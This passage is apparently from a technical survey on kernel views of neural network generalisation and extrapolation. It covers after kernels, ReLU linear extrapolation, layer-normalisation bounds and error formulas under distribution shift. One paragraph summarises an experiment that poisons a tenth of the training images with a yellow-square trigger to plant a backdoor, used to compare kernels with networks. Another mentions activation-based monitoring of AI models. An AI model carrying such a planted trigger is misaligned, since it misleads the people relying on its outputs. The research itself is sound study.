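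An RFM has no counterpart to those layers, since $M$ can only stretch, shrink and mix the original coordinates. Researchers can work around this by applying an RFM to features a network has already learned. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) uses RFMs on the internal activations of AI models to find directions that correspond to concepts. According to the paper, RFMs are especially useful when a concept depends on several directions, or on one direction in a nonlinear way.

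### The after kernel

Another way to get a learned kernel is to train a network and compute its tangent kernel at the end. Long (2021) named this the "after kernel" in *Properties of the After Kernel* and used it to train support vector machines on pairs of image classes. For fully connected networks on handwritten digits, and for convolutional networks on cats and dogs, these machines were much more accurate than those using the kernel from before training. For much of training, the kernel machine also had a lower test error than the network that supplied its kernel, though the network eventually caught up.

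In most cases the after kernel was less sensitive than the initial kernel to shifting an image by a pixel, rotating it slightly or zooming in. But in convolutional networks it was more sensitive to swapping two quarters of the image.

Schwab, Kelly and colleagues (2025, *Training NTK to Generalize with KARE*) found that a kernel machine using the after kernel beat the original network in every simulation. They also tried fitting a kernel regression to the network's remaining errors and adding the result to the network's output, but the kernel machine alone consistently did better.

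Such a kernel machine can match a typical network because the network is already a linear rule in the after kernel's feature space. The network's output is a weighted sum of its last hidden activations, and those activations are among the gradients that make up the tangent kernel's feature map. Since training has constructed the features, refitting the kernel machine only has to find a rule about as good as the network's.

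A kernel machine that uses a trained network's final kernel may learn a different function from the network. The model $u_1v_1x_1 + u_2v_2x_2$ from the previous section predicted 0.14 at (0, 1) after training from small initial weights. A kernel machine with that model's final kernel factors, fitted to the same training example, also matches the label but predicts 0.07 at (0, 1), half as much. The training data barely constrain predictions in that direction.

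Engel, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, tested for such differences by fitting kernel machines with a normalised approximation to the after kernel and comparing them with the networks one prediction at a time. For ResNet-18, the two models' accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. The rank correlation between their confidence in the correct class was 0.78, so they put about 89% of pairs of test images in the same order. Across all the networks tested, this correlation ranged from 0.70 to 0.88.

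They also trained a network on images, a tenth of which had a yellow square and a false label, so that the network would give that label to any image with the square. On clean images, the approximate after kernel came within half a point of the network's accuracy, and a kernel built from the last hidden layer alone came within 3.5 points. On test images with the square, the approximate after kernel still matched the network's accuracy almost exactly, but the last-layer kernel differed from it by 81 points. Qadeer and colleagues had found last-layer kernels only marginally worse than full tangent kernels on ordinary test data. A kernel can therefore be a good substitute for a network on familiar inputs but a very poor one on altered inputs.

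### Learned kernels, or unexplained learning?

Schwab and colleagues conclude that training a network amounts to learning a kernel implicitly. As evidence, they trained a tangent kernel directly, adjusting its parameters to minimise an estimate of the kernel machine's test error. The resulting machine consistently matched or beat the ordinary trained network and its after kernel, and it performed as well as RFMs on a standard collection of tabular datasets. Kernel machines can therefore be as accurate as networks on some tasks when they learn their kernels. But the directly trained kernel has as many adjustable parameters as the network, so theorems about the limits of what a fixed kernel can learn no longer apply to it.

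*Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran, 2022) provides the main evidence for the opposite reading, that the kernel view doesn't explain how the kernel is learned. Vyas and colleagues confirmed that the kernel extracted from a trained network, called the after kernel, performs about as well as the network when refitted to the same training data. They then extracted after kernels from networks trained on between 500 and 1,024,000 images and fitted each kernel to only 500 images. The kernels from larger training sets did better, so the additional data had improved the kernel itself.

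They also measured how quickly error falls as the number of examples $n$ grows. The network's error fell roughly as $n^{-0.307}$, while the error of a fixed kernel taken from a network trained on 64,000 images fell roughly as $n^{-0.097}$. Ten times the data would halve the network's error but cut the kernel's by only a fifth. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the kernel starts with features learned from those images and so has less error left to remove. Still, a kernel frozen at any one stage doesn't account for how the network improves with data.

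RFMs are meant to supply the missing account. Radhakrishnan and colleagues propose that networks also learn features through the gradient outer product, so that in each layer with weights $W$, the matrix $W^{T}W$ is proportional to this product. In networks trained on the 121 tabular datasets, the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85, although the first layer's weights started near zero, which favours agreement. They prove the proposal only in restricted cases, such as training one layer at a time. On Pasternak's noisy labels, the RFM's update missed features that networks found, which suggests that the rule is incomplete.

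The two readings are compatible, since a finished network can be close to a kernel machine even if no one can predict its kernel. The second reading matters more for reliability on unfamiliar inputs. In the two-input example, the model is a kernel machine whether or not $x_2$ affects the label, and its error at (1, 100) comes entirely from the distance it learned.

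## What does a trained network output far from its training data?

Far enough from the training data, the shape of a network's output depends mostly on its architecture. With ReLU activations, the output eventually follows a straight line. Adding a single layer of layer normalisation, a common component, makes it level off instead. Training still sets the slope of the line or the value at which the output levels off, and either can be badly wrong.

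### Why ReLU networks become linear

Far enough along any ray from the origin, no neuron in a finite ReLU network switches on or off, and the network's output is exactly a straight line. Points on the ray have the form $tv$, where $v$ is a fixed direction and $t$ grows with distance. A first-layer neuron with weights $w$ and offset $b$ outputs $\sigma(t\,(w \cdot v) + b)$, where $\sigma$ is the ReLU function. The argument of $\sigma$ changes sign at most once as $t$ grows. After that, the neuron either stays off and outputs zero, or stays on and its output is a straight-line function of $t$. Once all first-layer neurons have stopped switching, the second layer's inputs are straight-line functions of $t$, so each of its neurons can switch at most once more. The same argument applies to each later layer.

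This doesn't tell us how large that distance is. For infinitely wide two-layer networks in the NTK limit, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the slope along any ray approaches a constant, and that it comes within $\epsilon$ of it once $t$ is of order $1/\epsilon$. The rate makes sense if we count the neurons that have yet to switch. When $w$ and $b$ are standard normal and $v$ has length 1, the share of neurons that switch beyond distance $t$ is about $0.32/t$, or 0.3% at $t = 100$.

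Finite networks also become linear quickly outside the training range. Xu and colleagues fitted straight lines to trained networks' predictions there, and the lines always explained more than 99% of the variation, across different depths, widths, learning rates and batch sizes.

A network can extrapolate along a nearly straight line and still have the wrong slope, as the training pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) show. The infinitely wide ReLU network from the second section predicted 3.65 at $x = 5$. Its prediction rises by 0.652 between $x = 5$ and $x = 6$, already very close to the limiting slope of 0.651. On the negative side the slope settles at 0.20. If the true rule is $y = x$, both slopes are too small and the error grows without limit. At $x = 50$ the network predicts 33.0, and at $x = -50$ it predicts $-10.3$.

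### Which functions a ReLU network can extrapolate

A ReLU network can match a function far from the data only if that function is nearly linear along every ray from the origin. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, networks failed to extrapolate quadratics, cosines and square roots. With suitable training settings, they did extrapolate the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, which has kinks but is linear along each ray.

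Even a linear target needs the right training data. Xu and colleagues proved that an infinitely wide two-layer network learns $\beta \cdot x$ everywhere, as the number of examples grows, if the training distribution covers every direction from the origin. A companion result needs only $2d$ examples in $d$ dimensions, namely the vectors of an orthogonal basis and their negatives. For the two-layer ReLU kernel without offsets, this follows from an identity:

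$$\Theta(x, x') - \Theta(x, -x') = x \cdot x'$$

If the training data contains $-x_i$ with label $-y_i$ for every input $x_i$ with label $y_i$, the fitted function gives the two inputs opposite weights. The prediction is then a weighted sum of the dot products $x \cdot x_i$, so it is linear in $x$. If it matches a linear target on a basis, it matches that target everywhere.

In one dimension, a network trained on $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ therefore predicts exactly $x$. A network trained on $(1, 1)$ alone still predicts $x$ for positive inputs, but predicts 0 for all negative inputs because their similarity to the training input is zero. Ordinary linear regression through the origin would need only one example to recover the whole line. Predicting exactly $x$ also requires leaving out the offsets. With offsets, the same two examples give a slope of only 0.59 far from the data.

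When Xu and colleagues held one coordinate constant in training, or restricted some coordinates to one sign, the extrapolation error on linear targets became much larger. The recursive feature machine in the previous section failed in a similar way when $x_2$ never varied. Xu and colleagues suggest this is one reason spurious correlations do harm. If the training photographs show camels only in deserts, some combinations of features are missing, and training does not determine how the network should handle them. The theorem covers only linear targets, so applying it to photographs is an analogy.

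Networks with other activations extrapolate differently. In the same experiments, tanh networks extrapolated a tanh target when the training range was wide enough, but failed on other targets. Two-layer networks with a quadratic activation extrapolated a quadratic target, while four-layer ones did not, because stacking quadratic layers produces higher-degree polynomials. An activation therefore helps when it resembles the target function, and choosing such an activation requires knowing or guessing the function's form beforehand.

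### When the architecture matches the algorithm

Some networks extrapolate well on highly nonlinear tasks. Graph neural networks, which operate on nodes joined by edges, can find shortest paths in graphs much larger than any they trained on. Each node holds a vector. At every step, a small ordinary network computes a message from each neighbour, and the node combines the messages, usually by adding them.

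The Bellman–Ford algorithm solves the shortest-path problem in a similar series of steps. If $d_k(u)$ is the shortest distance to node $u$ using at most $k$ edges, and $w(v,u)$ is the length of the edge from $v$ to $u$, then

$$d_k(u) = \min_{v}\,\big[\,d_{k-1}(v) + w(v,u)\,\big]$$

where $v$ ranges over the neighbours of $u$. If the graph network combines messages by taking their minimum, the small network inside it only has to learn to add two numbers. Addition is linear, so a ReLU network can extrapolate it. If the graph network adds its messages instead, the small network has to reproduce the effect of the minimum, which is nonlinear. It can do so within the training range but generally not beyond it.

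Xu and colleagues call this match linear algorithmic alignment, and they tested it on three tasks. For shortest paths, networks that took minimums extrapolated to graphs with new sizes, structures and edge lengths much better than networks that added. Another task was to find the largest number of edges at any node. Xu and colleagues proved that networks which only add cannot extrapolate well on this task, and that a one-layer network which takes a maximum at the end learns the right answer if its training graphs are varied enough. Graphs in which every node has the same number of edges, such as simple cycles, are not varied enough, and training on them led to larger errors.

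For the third task, predicting the motion of bodies under gravity, Xu and colleagues kept the architecture and changed the input. For each pair of bodies, they supplied the mass times the displacement divided by the cube of the distance. The network could have computed this quantity from its existing inputs, so it gained no information, but the rest of the problem became nearly linear. The network then extrapolated better to new masses and distances.

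In all three tasks, the choice of architecture or input mattered less within the training range than beyond it. A good test score on graphs like those in the training data is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned the algorithm. The successes also depended on people already knowing which nonlinear step the task required.

### When the training data are far from the origin

The linear result holds the training data in place and moves the test input outwards. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, studies the reverse case, in which all the training inputs move infinitely far away in one direction and the test input stays near the origin. The two cases differ because the ReLU tangent kernel depends on lengths and angles measured from the origin. They would be the same for a Gaussian kernel, which depends only on the difference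 between two inputs. Kim concludes that in the reverse case an infinitely wide two-layer network extrapolates quadratically, with every derivative beyond the second equal to zero.

In one dimension we can check this directly. Suppose the network trains on the single example $(-t, -t)$, which lies on the line $y = x$. As $t$ grows, the average prediction approaches

$$f(x) = -\frac{1}{2\pi} + \frac{x}{2} - \frac{x \arctan x}{\pi}$$

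Near the origin, $x \arctan x$ is close to $x^2$, so the prediction is roughly $-0.16 + 0.5x - 0.32x^2$. But the fourth derivative at the origin is not zero, which contradicts the strict form of the theorem, at least in this example. Farther out, the curve straightens, approaching $x + 0.16$ on the negative side and a constant 0.16 on the positive side, in agreement with Xu and colleagues. Kim's paper is purely theoretical, and the situation it describes is unusual in practice because people normally shift their inputs to average zero.

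### How layer normalisation bounds the output

Straight-line growth in a network's output can be dangerous. Ziomek and colleagues give the example of a robot arm controlled by a network that converts camera images into voltages. If the scene is brighter than any in the training data, the network might output an extreme voltage. They also proved that for an infinitely wide, fully connected network with ReLU or similar activations, there is always some finite training set for which the average output over random initializations has no upper limit.

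The tangent kernel of such a network grows without bound as one of its inputs gets longer, and it is positive whenever the angle between the two inputs is less than 90 degrees. Ziomek and colleagues choose training inputs that all lie within 90 degrees of one another, with labels that aren't all zero, so the growing terms cannot cancel in every direction. The theorem guarantees that such datasets exist but doesn't apply to every dataset. If all the labels are zero, for instance, the average output is zero everywhere.

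Layer normalisation removes the cause of this growth. It subtracts the mean of a layer's activations from each activation, then divides by their standard deviation. Multiplying all the activations by 10 leaves the result unchanged, so the output doesn't depend on their overall size. Ziomek and colleagues proved that if a network has at least one such layer anywhere, the similarity of an input to itself, $\Theta(x,x)$, never exceeds some constant $C$.

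A bound on the output follows from the two ways of writing a kernel machine. The average trained network is $f(x) = w \cdot \varphi(x)$, where $w$ is the shortest vector that fits the labels. Its squared length is

$$\|w\|^2 = Y^{T}\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,Y \;\le\; \frac{\|Y\|^2}{\lambda_{\min}} \;\le\; \frac{n \max|y|^2}{\lambda_{\min}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the similarity table. The length of the feature vector $\varphi(x)$ is $\sqrt{\Theta(x,x)}$, which is at most $\sqrt{C}$. A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so

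$$|f(x)| \;\le\; \|w\|\,\|\varphi(x)\| \;\le\; \max|y|\,\sqrt{\frac{Cn}{\lambda_{\min}}}$$

for every input, however far away.

The paper's printed bound, $n\sqrt{C \max|y|/\lambda_{\min}}$, cannot be right. Doubling the labels doubles the average output but raises this bound by a factor of only 1.41. If the only training example has self-similarity 1 and label 100, the network outputs 100 at that example, but the printed bound is 10. The error doesn't affect the conclusion that the output is bounded.

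The bound can be too large to be useful in practice, because it grows with the dataset and as $\lambda_{\min}$ shrinks. With 10,000 examples, $C = 1$ and $\lambda_{\min} = 0.01$, it allows outputs up to 1,000 times the largest label. Ziomek and colleagues describe their result as a certificate of safety for critical tasks, though they acknowledge that it reflects the worst case. An engineer would still need to know whether the equipment can tolerate outputs as large as the bound.

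The guarantee also depends on how the network was trained. Ziomek and colleagues show that some networks with layer normalisation can have weights that fit the training data as well as possible but produce arbitrarily large outputs elsewhere. In the infinite-width limit, gradient descent avoids such weights because it finds the minimum-norm solution.

If we put layer normalisation after the first layer of the infinitely wide ReLU network in the two-point example, the kernel still depends on the angle between inputs but loses the factor $\|x\|\,\|x'\|$.

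| Input $x$ | Without layer normalisation | With layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| $-50$ | $-10.3$ | $-0.29$ |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 3.65 | 1.01 |
| 50 | 33.0 | 0.93 |

Here $C$ is 1 and $\lambda_{\min}$ is 0.357, so the bound is 2.37, and the prediction never rises above 1.07. Whether normalisation improves the prediction depends on the true relationship. If $y = x$ continues to hold, the normalised network is off by 49 at $x = 50$, and the ordinary one by only 17. If the true value levels off near 1, the normalised network is nearly right and the ordinary one is off by 32. Ziomek and colleagues also note that a bounded prediction may be wrong, and that continuing a linear trend is preferable for some data.

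### Tests on proteins and faces

Ziomek and colleagues first trained networks with two hidden layers of 128 neurons on points from a line, a parabola and a sine wave. Networks without layer normalisation continued whatever trend they had learned at the edge of the data, while the outputs of networks with it soon levelled off. The position of the normalisation hardly mattered. The infinite-width prediction therefore seems to hold for networks of modest width.

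The next experiment used a dataset of 45,730 protein structures. From nine physical and chemical features, the models predicted a measure of how far the atoms in one structure deviate from their positions in another. The training set contained only proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, and the OOD test set contained all the larger ones. The comparison included XGBoost, a widely used method that adds up the predictions of many decision trees. The scores are $R^2$ values, which are 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average label of the test set.

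| Model | ID $R^2$ | OOD $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation before every hidden layer | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Before the first hidden layer only | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Before the second hidden layer only | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| No layer normalisation | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| XGBoost | 0.61 | 0.27 |

The ID scores are almost the same, so they don't predict the gap on larger proteins. Networks without normalisation made more extreme predictions, and their errors grew fastest with surface area. This supports the theory, but bounded predictions alone evidently don't explain the normalised networks' success. XGBoost's predictions are also bounded, because a decision tree outputs one of a fixed set of values, yet it had the lowest OOD score. The normalised networks must also have levelled off at more suitable values, which the theorem does not guarantee.

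In the last test, the networks estimated people's ages from photographs, using features from a frozen, pretrained image network. They trained on faces labelled White, Black, Asian or Indian, and the OOD test used faces from the remaining category, "Others". With layer normalisation at every layer, $R^2$ was 0.66 on ID faces and 0.42 on OOD faces. With normalisation at the first layer only, it was 0.68 and 0.47. Normalising only the second layer gave a lower OOD score, but it was still clearly better than no normalisation.

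The position of the layer normalisation mattered more here than with the proteins, and the bound doesn't explain why. The photographs are also a weak test of behaviour far from the training data, because nothing suggests that faces from an unrepresented group have much longer feature vectors than those in the training set. Layer normalisation may have helped for some reason other than preventing runaway growth.

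### Drift towards a constant prediction

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that the predictions of image and text networks often approach a constant, rather than growing linearly, as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is close to the best prediction the network could make without seeing the input. Under squared loss, that is the average training label. For a classifier, it is the frequency of each class in the training data, such as 10% each for ten equally common classes.

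The experiments covered eight datasets, including corrupted photographs, sketches of familiar objects, skin images from other countries and product reviews by new customers. Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a simple classifier to tell it from the training data. The easier it was to tell them apart, the closer the network's predictions generally were to the constant. The evidence from the reviews is weaker because the OOD set contained only reviews that the network had misclassified, and wrong predictions are likely to be closer to the constant anyway.

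Outputs shrinking towards zero would not explain all of these results, because some of the networks predicted both an average and a spread, and the predicted spread grew as the inputs became stranger. Kang and colleagues propose instead that the signal from an unfamiliar input fades as it passes through the layers. The weight matrices of a trained network respond strongly to only a few directions, and the internal features of training inputs tend to lie along them. The features of unfamiliar inputs fit these directions less well, so the output comes mostly from the biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. When Kang and colleagues calculated what a network would output if one of its late layers received no signal, the result was close to the best constant prediction.

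Their theory supports parts of this account. They prove that a deep ReLU classifier without biases has a small output if an input's features fall outside a single direction at some layer. They don't prove that the features of unfamiliar inputs fall outside it. If one bias is added at the end of the network, its trained value depends on the labels of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. It therefore matches the best constant only if those examples are representative of the rest.

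Linear growth and drift towards a constant are compatible because they involve different kinds of distance from the training data. Xu and colleagues make an input longer while keeping its direction fixed. Blurring a photograph or replacing it with a sketch mainly changes its direction, since pixel values have a limited range, and Kang and colleagues assume in their theory that inputs have length at most 1. Suppose a model has learned $f(x) = 0.5 + u \cdot x$, where $u$ has length 1, from inputs of length 1 that lie close to $u$ or $-u$. In 10,000 dimensions, the dot product of $u$ and a random input of length 1 is typically about 0.01 in size, so the prediction is within about 0.01 of the constant 0.5. Making the same input 1,000 times longer moves the prediction by about 10.

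The drift doesn't depend on layer normalisation. Kang and colleagues saw similar trends in networks with layer normalisation, with batch normalisation (which rescales activations using statistics from a batch of examples) and with neither.

Some unfamiliar inputs instead move a network's predictions away from the constant. When Kang and colleagues altered handwritten digits to fool a classifier, its predictions moved away from the constant and its internal features became larger. A network that estimated age from faces drifted towards the constant when they blurred the images, but away from it when they added isolated noisy pixels. The noise raised the estimated ages, perhaps because the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can therefore produce a strong response if it contains a pattern the network has learned to detect, and the prediction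 may then be confident and wrong.

Designers can make use of this drift where it occurs. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible answer. The reward was 1 for a correct class, $-4$ for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction is $-3.5$ for every class and 0 for declining. As the images became noisier, the networks declined more often, without any separate mechanism for detecting unfamiliar inputs. An ordinary classifier trained on the same images had no option to decline and kept answering.

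Nobody seems to have tested the pattern independently on new datasets yet. Ziomek and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect the pattern in very high dimensions, where the ReLU tangent kernel is nearly constant for inputs of moderate length and most pairs of training inputs are close to orthogonal. Together, these properties make datasets that cause runaway growth unlikely. Like the near-linear kernel results in the second section, this argument applies better to inputs spread over all directions than to photographs. Their experiment on faces measured accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the predictions moved towards the average age.

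## How does error grow as test data move away from training data?

A kernel machine's error depends on how far the test data are from the training data, but also on which parts of the target function the machine failed to learn and how large those parts are on the test data. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived a formula for the average error of kernel regression when the training and test distributions differ.

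### Which components a kernel machine learns first

The formula splits the target function into components that the machine learns at different speeds. If the training inputs have distribution $p$, the components are the eigenfunctions $\psi_j$ of the kernel under $p$:

$$\int K(x,x')\,\psi_j(x')\,p(x')\,dx' = \lambda_j\,\psi_j(x)$$

Multiplying an eigenfunction $\psi_j$ by the kernel and averaging over the training distribution gives $\psi_j$ times a constant, its eigenvalue $\lambda_j$. Over the same distribution, the square of each eigenfunction averages to 1, and the product of any two different eigenfunctions averages to 0. The target is a weighted sum of the eigenfunctions, $f^* = \sum_j a_j\psi_j$. The eigenvalues depend on the data as well as the kernel. For example, if the kernel is linear and the coordinates are independent with mean zero, each eigenfunction is a coordinate divided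 by its standard deviation, and its eigenvalue is that coordinate's variance.

Suppose we fit $n$ examples without regularisation. Averaged over random training sets, the fitted function contains a share $s_j$ of component $j$:

$$s_j = \frac{n\lambda_j}{n\lambda_j + \tau}, \qquad \sum_j s_j = n$$

The second equation fixes $\tau$. If $n$ or fewer eigenvalues are positive, $\tau$ is zero and the machine learns all of those components. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) describes this as a competition for a fixed budget. The shares add up to at most $n$, the number of examples, and to exactly $n$ when there is no regularisation. Components with large eigenvalues get most of the total. According to *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), under suitable conditions the in-distribution error is then roughly the part of the target beyond the first $n$ components.

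In one case with a linear kernel, the three input coordinates are Gaussian with variances 9, 1 and 0, so the third is always zero in training. With one training example, the condition $9/(9+\tau) + 1/(1+\tau) = 1$ gives $\tau = 3$. The machine learns 75% of the first component and 25% of the second on average, and a direct calculation gives the same percentages. With two examples, it learns both completely. It never learns how the label depends on the third coordinate, however many examples it is trained on.

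An eigenvalue can also be zero because the kernel cannot express a component that varies in training, such as $x_1^2$ for the linear kernel. Canatar and colleagues showed that such a component acts like extra label noise and disturbs the fit of the other components. A coordinate that is always zero in training has no such effect, so its absence goes unnoticed until testing.

### The overlap matrix and the error formula

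If the test inputs have a different distribution $\tilde p$, the eigenfunctions may have a different size there, and they may no longer be uncorrelated. The overlap matrix records both changes:

$$O_{jk} = \int \psi_j(x)\,\psi_k(x)\,\tilde p(x)\,dx$$

A diagonal entry of 9 means the component's average square is nine times as large on the test data as on the training data. If the two distributions are the same, $O$ is the identity matrix.

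Write $r_j = (1-s_j)\,a_j$ for the part of component $j$ that remains unlearned on average, and $\varepsilon^2$ for the variance of the label noise. The average squared error on the test distribution is

$$E = \sum_{j,k} O_{jk}\,r_j r_k \;+\; \frac{v'}{1-v}\Big(\varepsilon^2 + \sum_j r_j^2\Big), \qquad v = \frac1n\sum_j s_j^2, \quad v' = \frac1n\sum_j O_{jj}\,s_j^2$$

The first term is the error of the average prediction, which consists of the unlearned parts of the target as they appear in the test data. The second term is the variation between fitted functions caused by the random choice of training examples. Label noise and the unlearned parts both increase this variation.

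In the three-coordinate example, let the target be $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$, with no label noise. The first two components have $a_1 = 3$ and $a_2 = 1$, so after one training example both unlearned parts equal 0.75. If the first two variances are swapped in the test data, the diagonal entries of the overlap matrix are $1/9$ and 9. The first term of the formula is then 5.125 and the second is 1.875, for a total error of 7.

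| Test inputs | Error after 1 example | Error after 2 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as in training | 3.00 | 0 |
| Same variances, but $x_2 = -x_1/3$ always | 1.88 | 0 |
| Variances 1, 9 and 0 | 7.00 | 0 |
| Variances 9, 1 and 1 | 4.00 | 1 |
| Variances 9, 1 and 100 | 103.00 | 100 |

The second example removes all the error in the third row, even though the test inputs reach three times as far along $x_2$ as the training inputs did. A linear machine that has found the right coefficients can extrapolate in those directions without added error. In the last two rows, more data of the same kind would not remove the remaining error, which equals the variance of $x_3$ in the test data.

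Canatar and colleagues obtained the formula with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that they acknowledge is not fully rigorous. The formula gives the average error over training sets, so a particular machine's error may be higher or lower. *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models* (2025) uses a different method to calculate test error after a shift in the inputs and recovers earlier formulas for linear models.

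### When a shift lowers the error

The second row of the table shows that a shift can reduce the error. After one example, the machine tends to underestimate both coefficients. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ always have opposite signs, the two mistakes partly cancel. A shift can also help by making the unlearned components smaller. This probably explains why blurring photographs, which removes fine detail, could lower the error of linear interpolators in the experiment of Mallinar, Zane and colleagues.

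To test the formula on real data, Canatar and colleagues took 1,000 handwritten 8s and 9s and trained on samples drawn uniformly from them. They then adjusted the probabilities of the images in the test distribution, once to minimize the predicted error and once to maximize it. The errors of both NTK regression and three-layer ReLU networks with 2,000 units per layer closely followed the predicted curves. Images with a high probability in the low-error test distribution had a low probability in the high-error one.

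This is good evidence that the formula works for moderate shifts. But every test image could have appeared in the training data, so the experiment provides little evidence about unfamiliar inputs. As the optimisation continued, the easy distribution also concentrated on a single image, presumably one on which the machine was already accurate, so the improvement may only mean that the test became easier.

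Training on a distribution that differs from a fixed test distribution can also reduce error. The best training distribution for 30 images gave more weight to typical 8s and 9s, which lie close to the centre of their class in the kernel's feature space. Regression on samples from it had a lower error than regression on uniform samples. With more than 30 samples, its error could be higher than with uniform samples, because atypical digits rarely appeared.

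In a linear example, Canatar and colleagues considered a target that depends on 60 directions but has about 99.5% of its weight on 40 of them. They assumed that the test inputs vary equally in all 60 directions and that the labels have no noise. According to their formula, training on 40 examples that vary only in the 40 main directions gives an error of about 0.5% of the target's variance, while training on 40 examples that vary in all 60 directions gives an error of 33%. With 60 examples, the error from training on all directions falls to zero, but the error from training on only the main directions stays at about 0.5% however many examples are added. Narrow data can therefore be the better choice when examples are scarce, but they permanently limit accuracy in the directions they leave out.

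### Training data from a narrow range

Many components are only partly present in the training data. For example, a kernel on inputs between $-1$ and 1 might have two features, $\cos \pi x$ and $\cos 2\pi x$. If the training inputs cover the whole range evenly, both eigenvalues are 0.5. If they cover only the range from $-0.1$ to 0.1, both cosines stay near 1 and are almost the same, so the eigenvalues become about 1.85 and 0.001. The smaller eigenvalue corresponds roughly to the difference between the cosines, which is at most 0.14 in size within the narrow range but reaches 2 at $x = 1$.

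For a test over the whole range, the overlap entry of this weak component is about 500. Suppose we train on 100 examples from the narrow range, with label noise of standard deviation 0.1. The ID error is 0.0002, while the error over the whole range is 0.05, about 250 times as large, even though the kernel can express the target perfectly. The error grows because small mistakes in the weak component barely affect predictions in the narrow range but affect them strongly outside it.

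Canatar and colleagues ran a similar experiment with more cosines and a periodic target. When they trained the machine on a narrow interval, it fitted the target there once it had about one example per feature, but it needed about 250 per feature to match the target outside the interval. With Gaussian inputs, which always have some chance of landing far out, four per feature were enough. As the interval shrank, some eigenvalues fell so close to zero that the corresponding components effectively could not be learned.

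General guarantees are also unavailable when some test inputs lie where the training density is zero. *Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression* (2025) describes an earlier result on kernel regression with a penalty on the length of $w$. With a suitable penalty, no other method has a better worst-case error rate, as long as the ratio of test density to training density is bounded or has a bounded second moment. The ratio is infinite at those test inputs, so the guarantee does not apply.

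For the ReLU tangent kernel without offsets, predictions grow in proportion to the input's distance from the origin. If the target does too, doubling the length of the test inputs doubles every error and quadruples the squared error. This agrees with the straight-line growth of ReLU networks described in the previous section.

### Error that the final kernel cannot reach

The formula of Canatar and colleagues assumes a fixed kernel, so it applies to networks only in lazy training. Guo and colleagues proved a related theorem for networks whose tangent kernel changes during training. They concluded that the error remaining when training stops, $\Delta(x) = f^*(x) - f(x)$, lies close to the null space of the final tangent kernel, which consists of the components whose eigenvalue is zero.

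The argument is short for gradient flow on the squared loss. If $\Delta_j$ is the error in component $j$ of the current tangent kernel, the average squared error changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\int \Delta(x)^2\,p(x)\,dx = -4\sum_j \lambda_j\,\Delta_j^2$$

When training has stopped, the left side is zero. No term in the sum can be negative, so $\Delta_j$ must be zero wherever $\lambda_j$ is positive. Guo and colleagues extended this result to training on random batches with a small learning rate, using their stochastic version of the path-kernel formula.

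The theorem is limited because its proof averages the loss over the whole input distribution, as if the training data were unlimited. With only one training example in the three-coordinate problem, training stops while both learnable components still have large errors. The stopping condition is also a weak test for errors in components with small eigenvalues. An error of 1 in a component with eigenvalue 0.000001 adds only 0.000001 to the sum, so training can seem to have stopped long before it removes that error.

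The null space also depends on where training ends. The model $f(x) = uvx$ from the fourth section has the tangent kernel $(u^2+v^2)\,xx'$. If both weights start at exactly zero, this kernel is zero, the weights never move, and the whole target lies in the null space. Yet the model can represent $2x$, and a tiny change to the starting weights would let it learn that function. We can therefore use the theorem to identify what a finished network has failed to learn, but not to predict what the architecture is unable to learn. The theorem also covers error only under the training distribution, so it does not directly apply to other inputs.

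### A unit that switches on too late

Guo and colleagues illustrated the connection to unfamiliar inputs with a network of six ReLU units:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{6} a_i\,\sigma(x - b_i)$$

Each unit is off until $x$ exceeds its threshold $b_i$. The training data were 100 points on the line $y = 2x + 1$, with inputs from 0 to 1.98. In one run all six thresholds started at 1, while in the other the sixth started at 2, just beyond the last training input.

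In the second run, the sixth unit outputs zero for every training input. The derivatives of the network's output with respect to $a_6$ and $b_6$ are therefore zero there, and training never changes either parameter. The unit is on at $x = 3$, where the derivatives are 1 and $-a_6$, and at $x = 4$, where they are 2 and $-a_6$. So the outputs at larger inputs depend on two parameters that still have their starting values.

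To detect this, Guo and colleagues put the gradients at the training inputs into a matrix, one column per input, and computed its rank, the number of independent directions among the columns. They then added columns for the test inputs. In the first run, the extra columns left the rank unchanged, and the test loss fell steadily. In the second, they raised the rank throughout training, and the test loss remained higher. Guo and colleagues propose using this rank gap to diagnose extrapolation failure.

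The gap shows that some directions are untrained, but it doesn't measure how large the resulting error is. Suppose the other five units fit the line exactly, which is possible because $2\,\sigma(x + 0.5)$ equals $2x+1$ for all these inputs. The error at $x = 5$ is then $3a_6$, so it depends entirely on the starting value of $a_6$.

| Starting value of $a_6$ | Rank gap | Error at $x = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
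| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 |

A network can also fail when there is no gap. If the true relationship bends at $x = 3$, a network whose thresholds all lie inside the training range will continue along the old line, and the rank will not reveal the error.

Another problem with the diagnostic is that, in large networks, even an ordinary ID test image will generally add a new gradient direction and raise the rank. In a network with a million parameters, each output's gradient has a million coordinates, and the gradients from 50,000 training images usually span only a small part of that space. A useful measure would have to account for how much of the test gradient lies outside the training span and how strongly the output depends on that part.

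### Digits and letters

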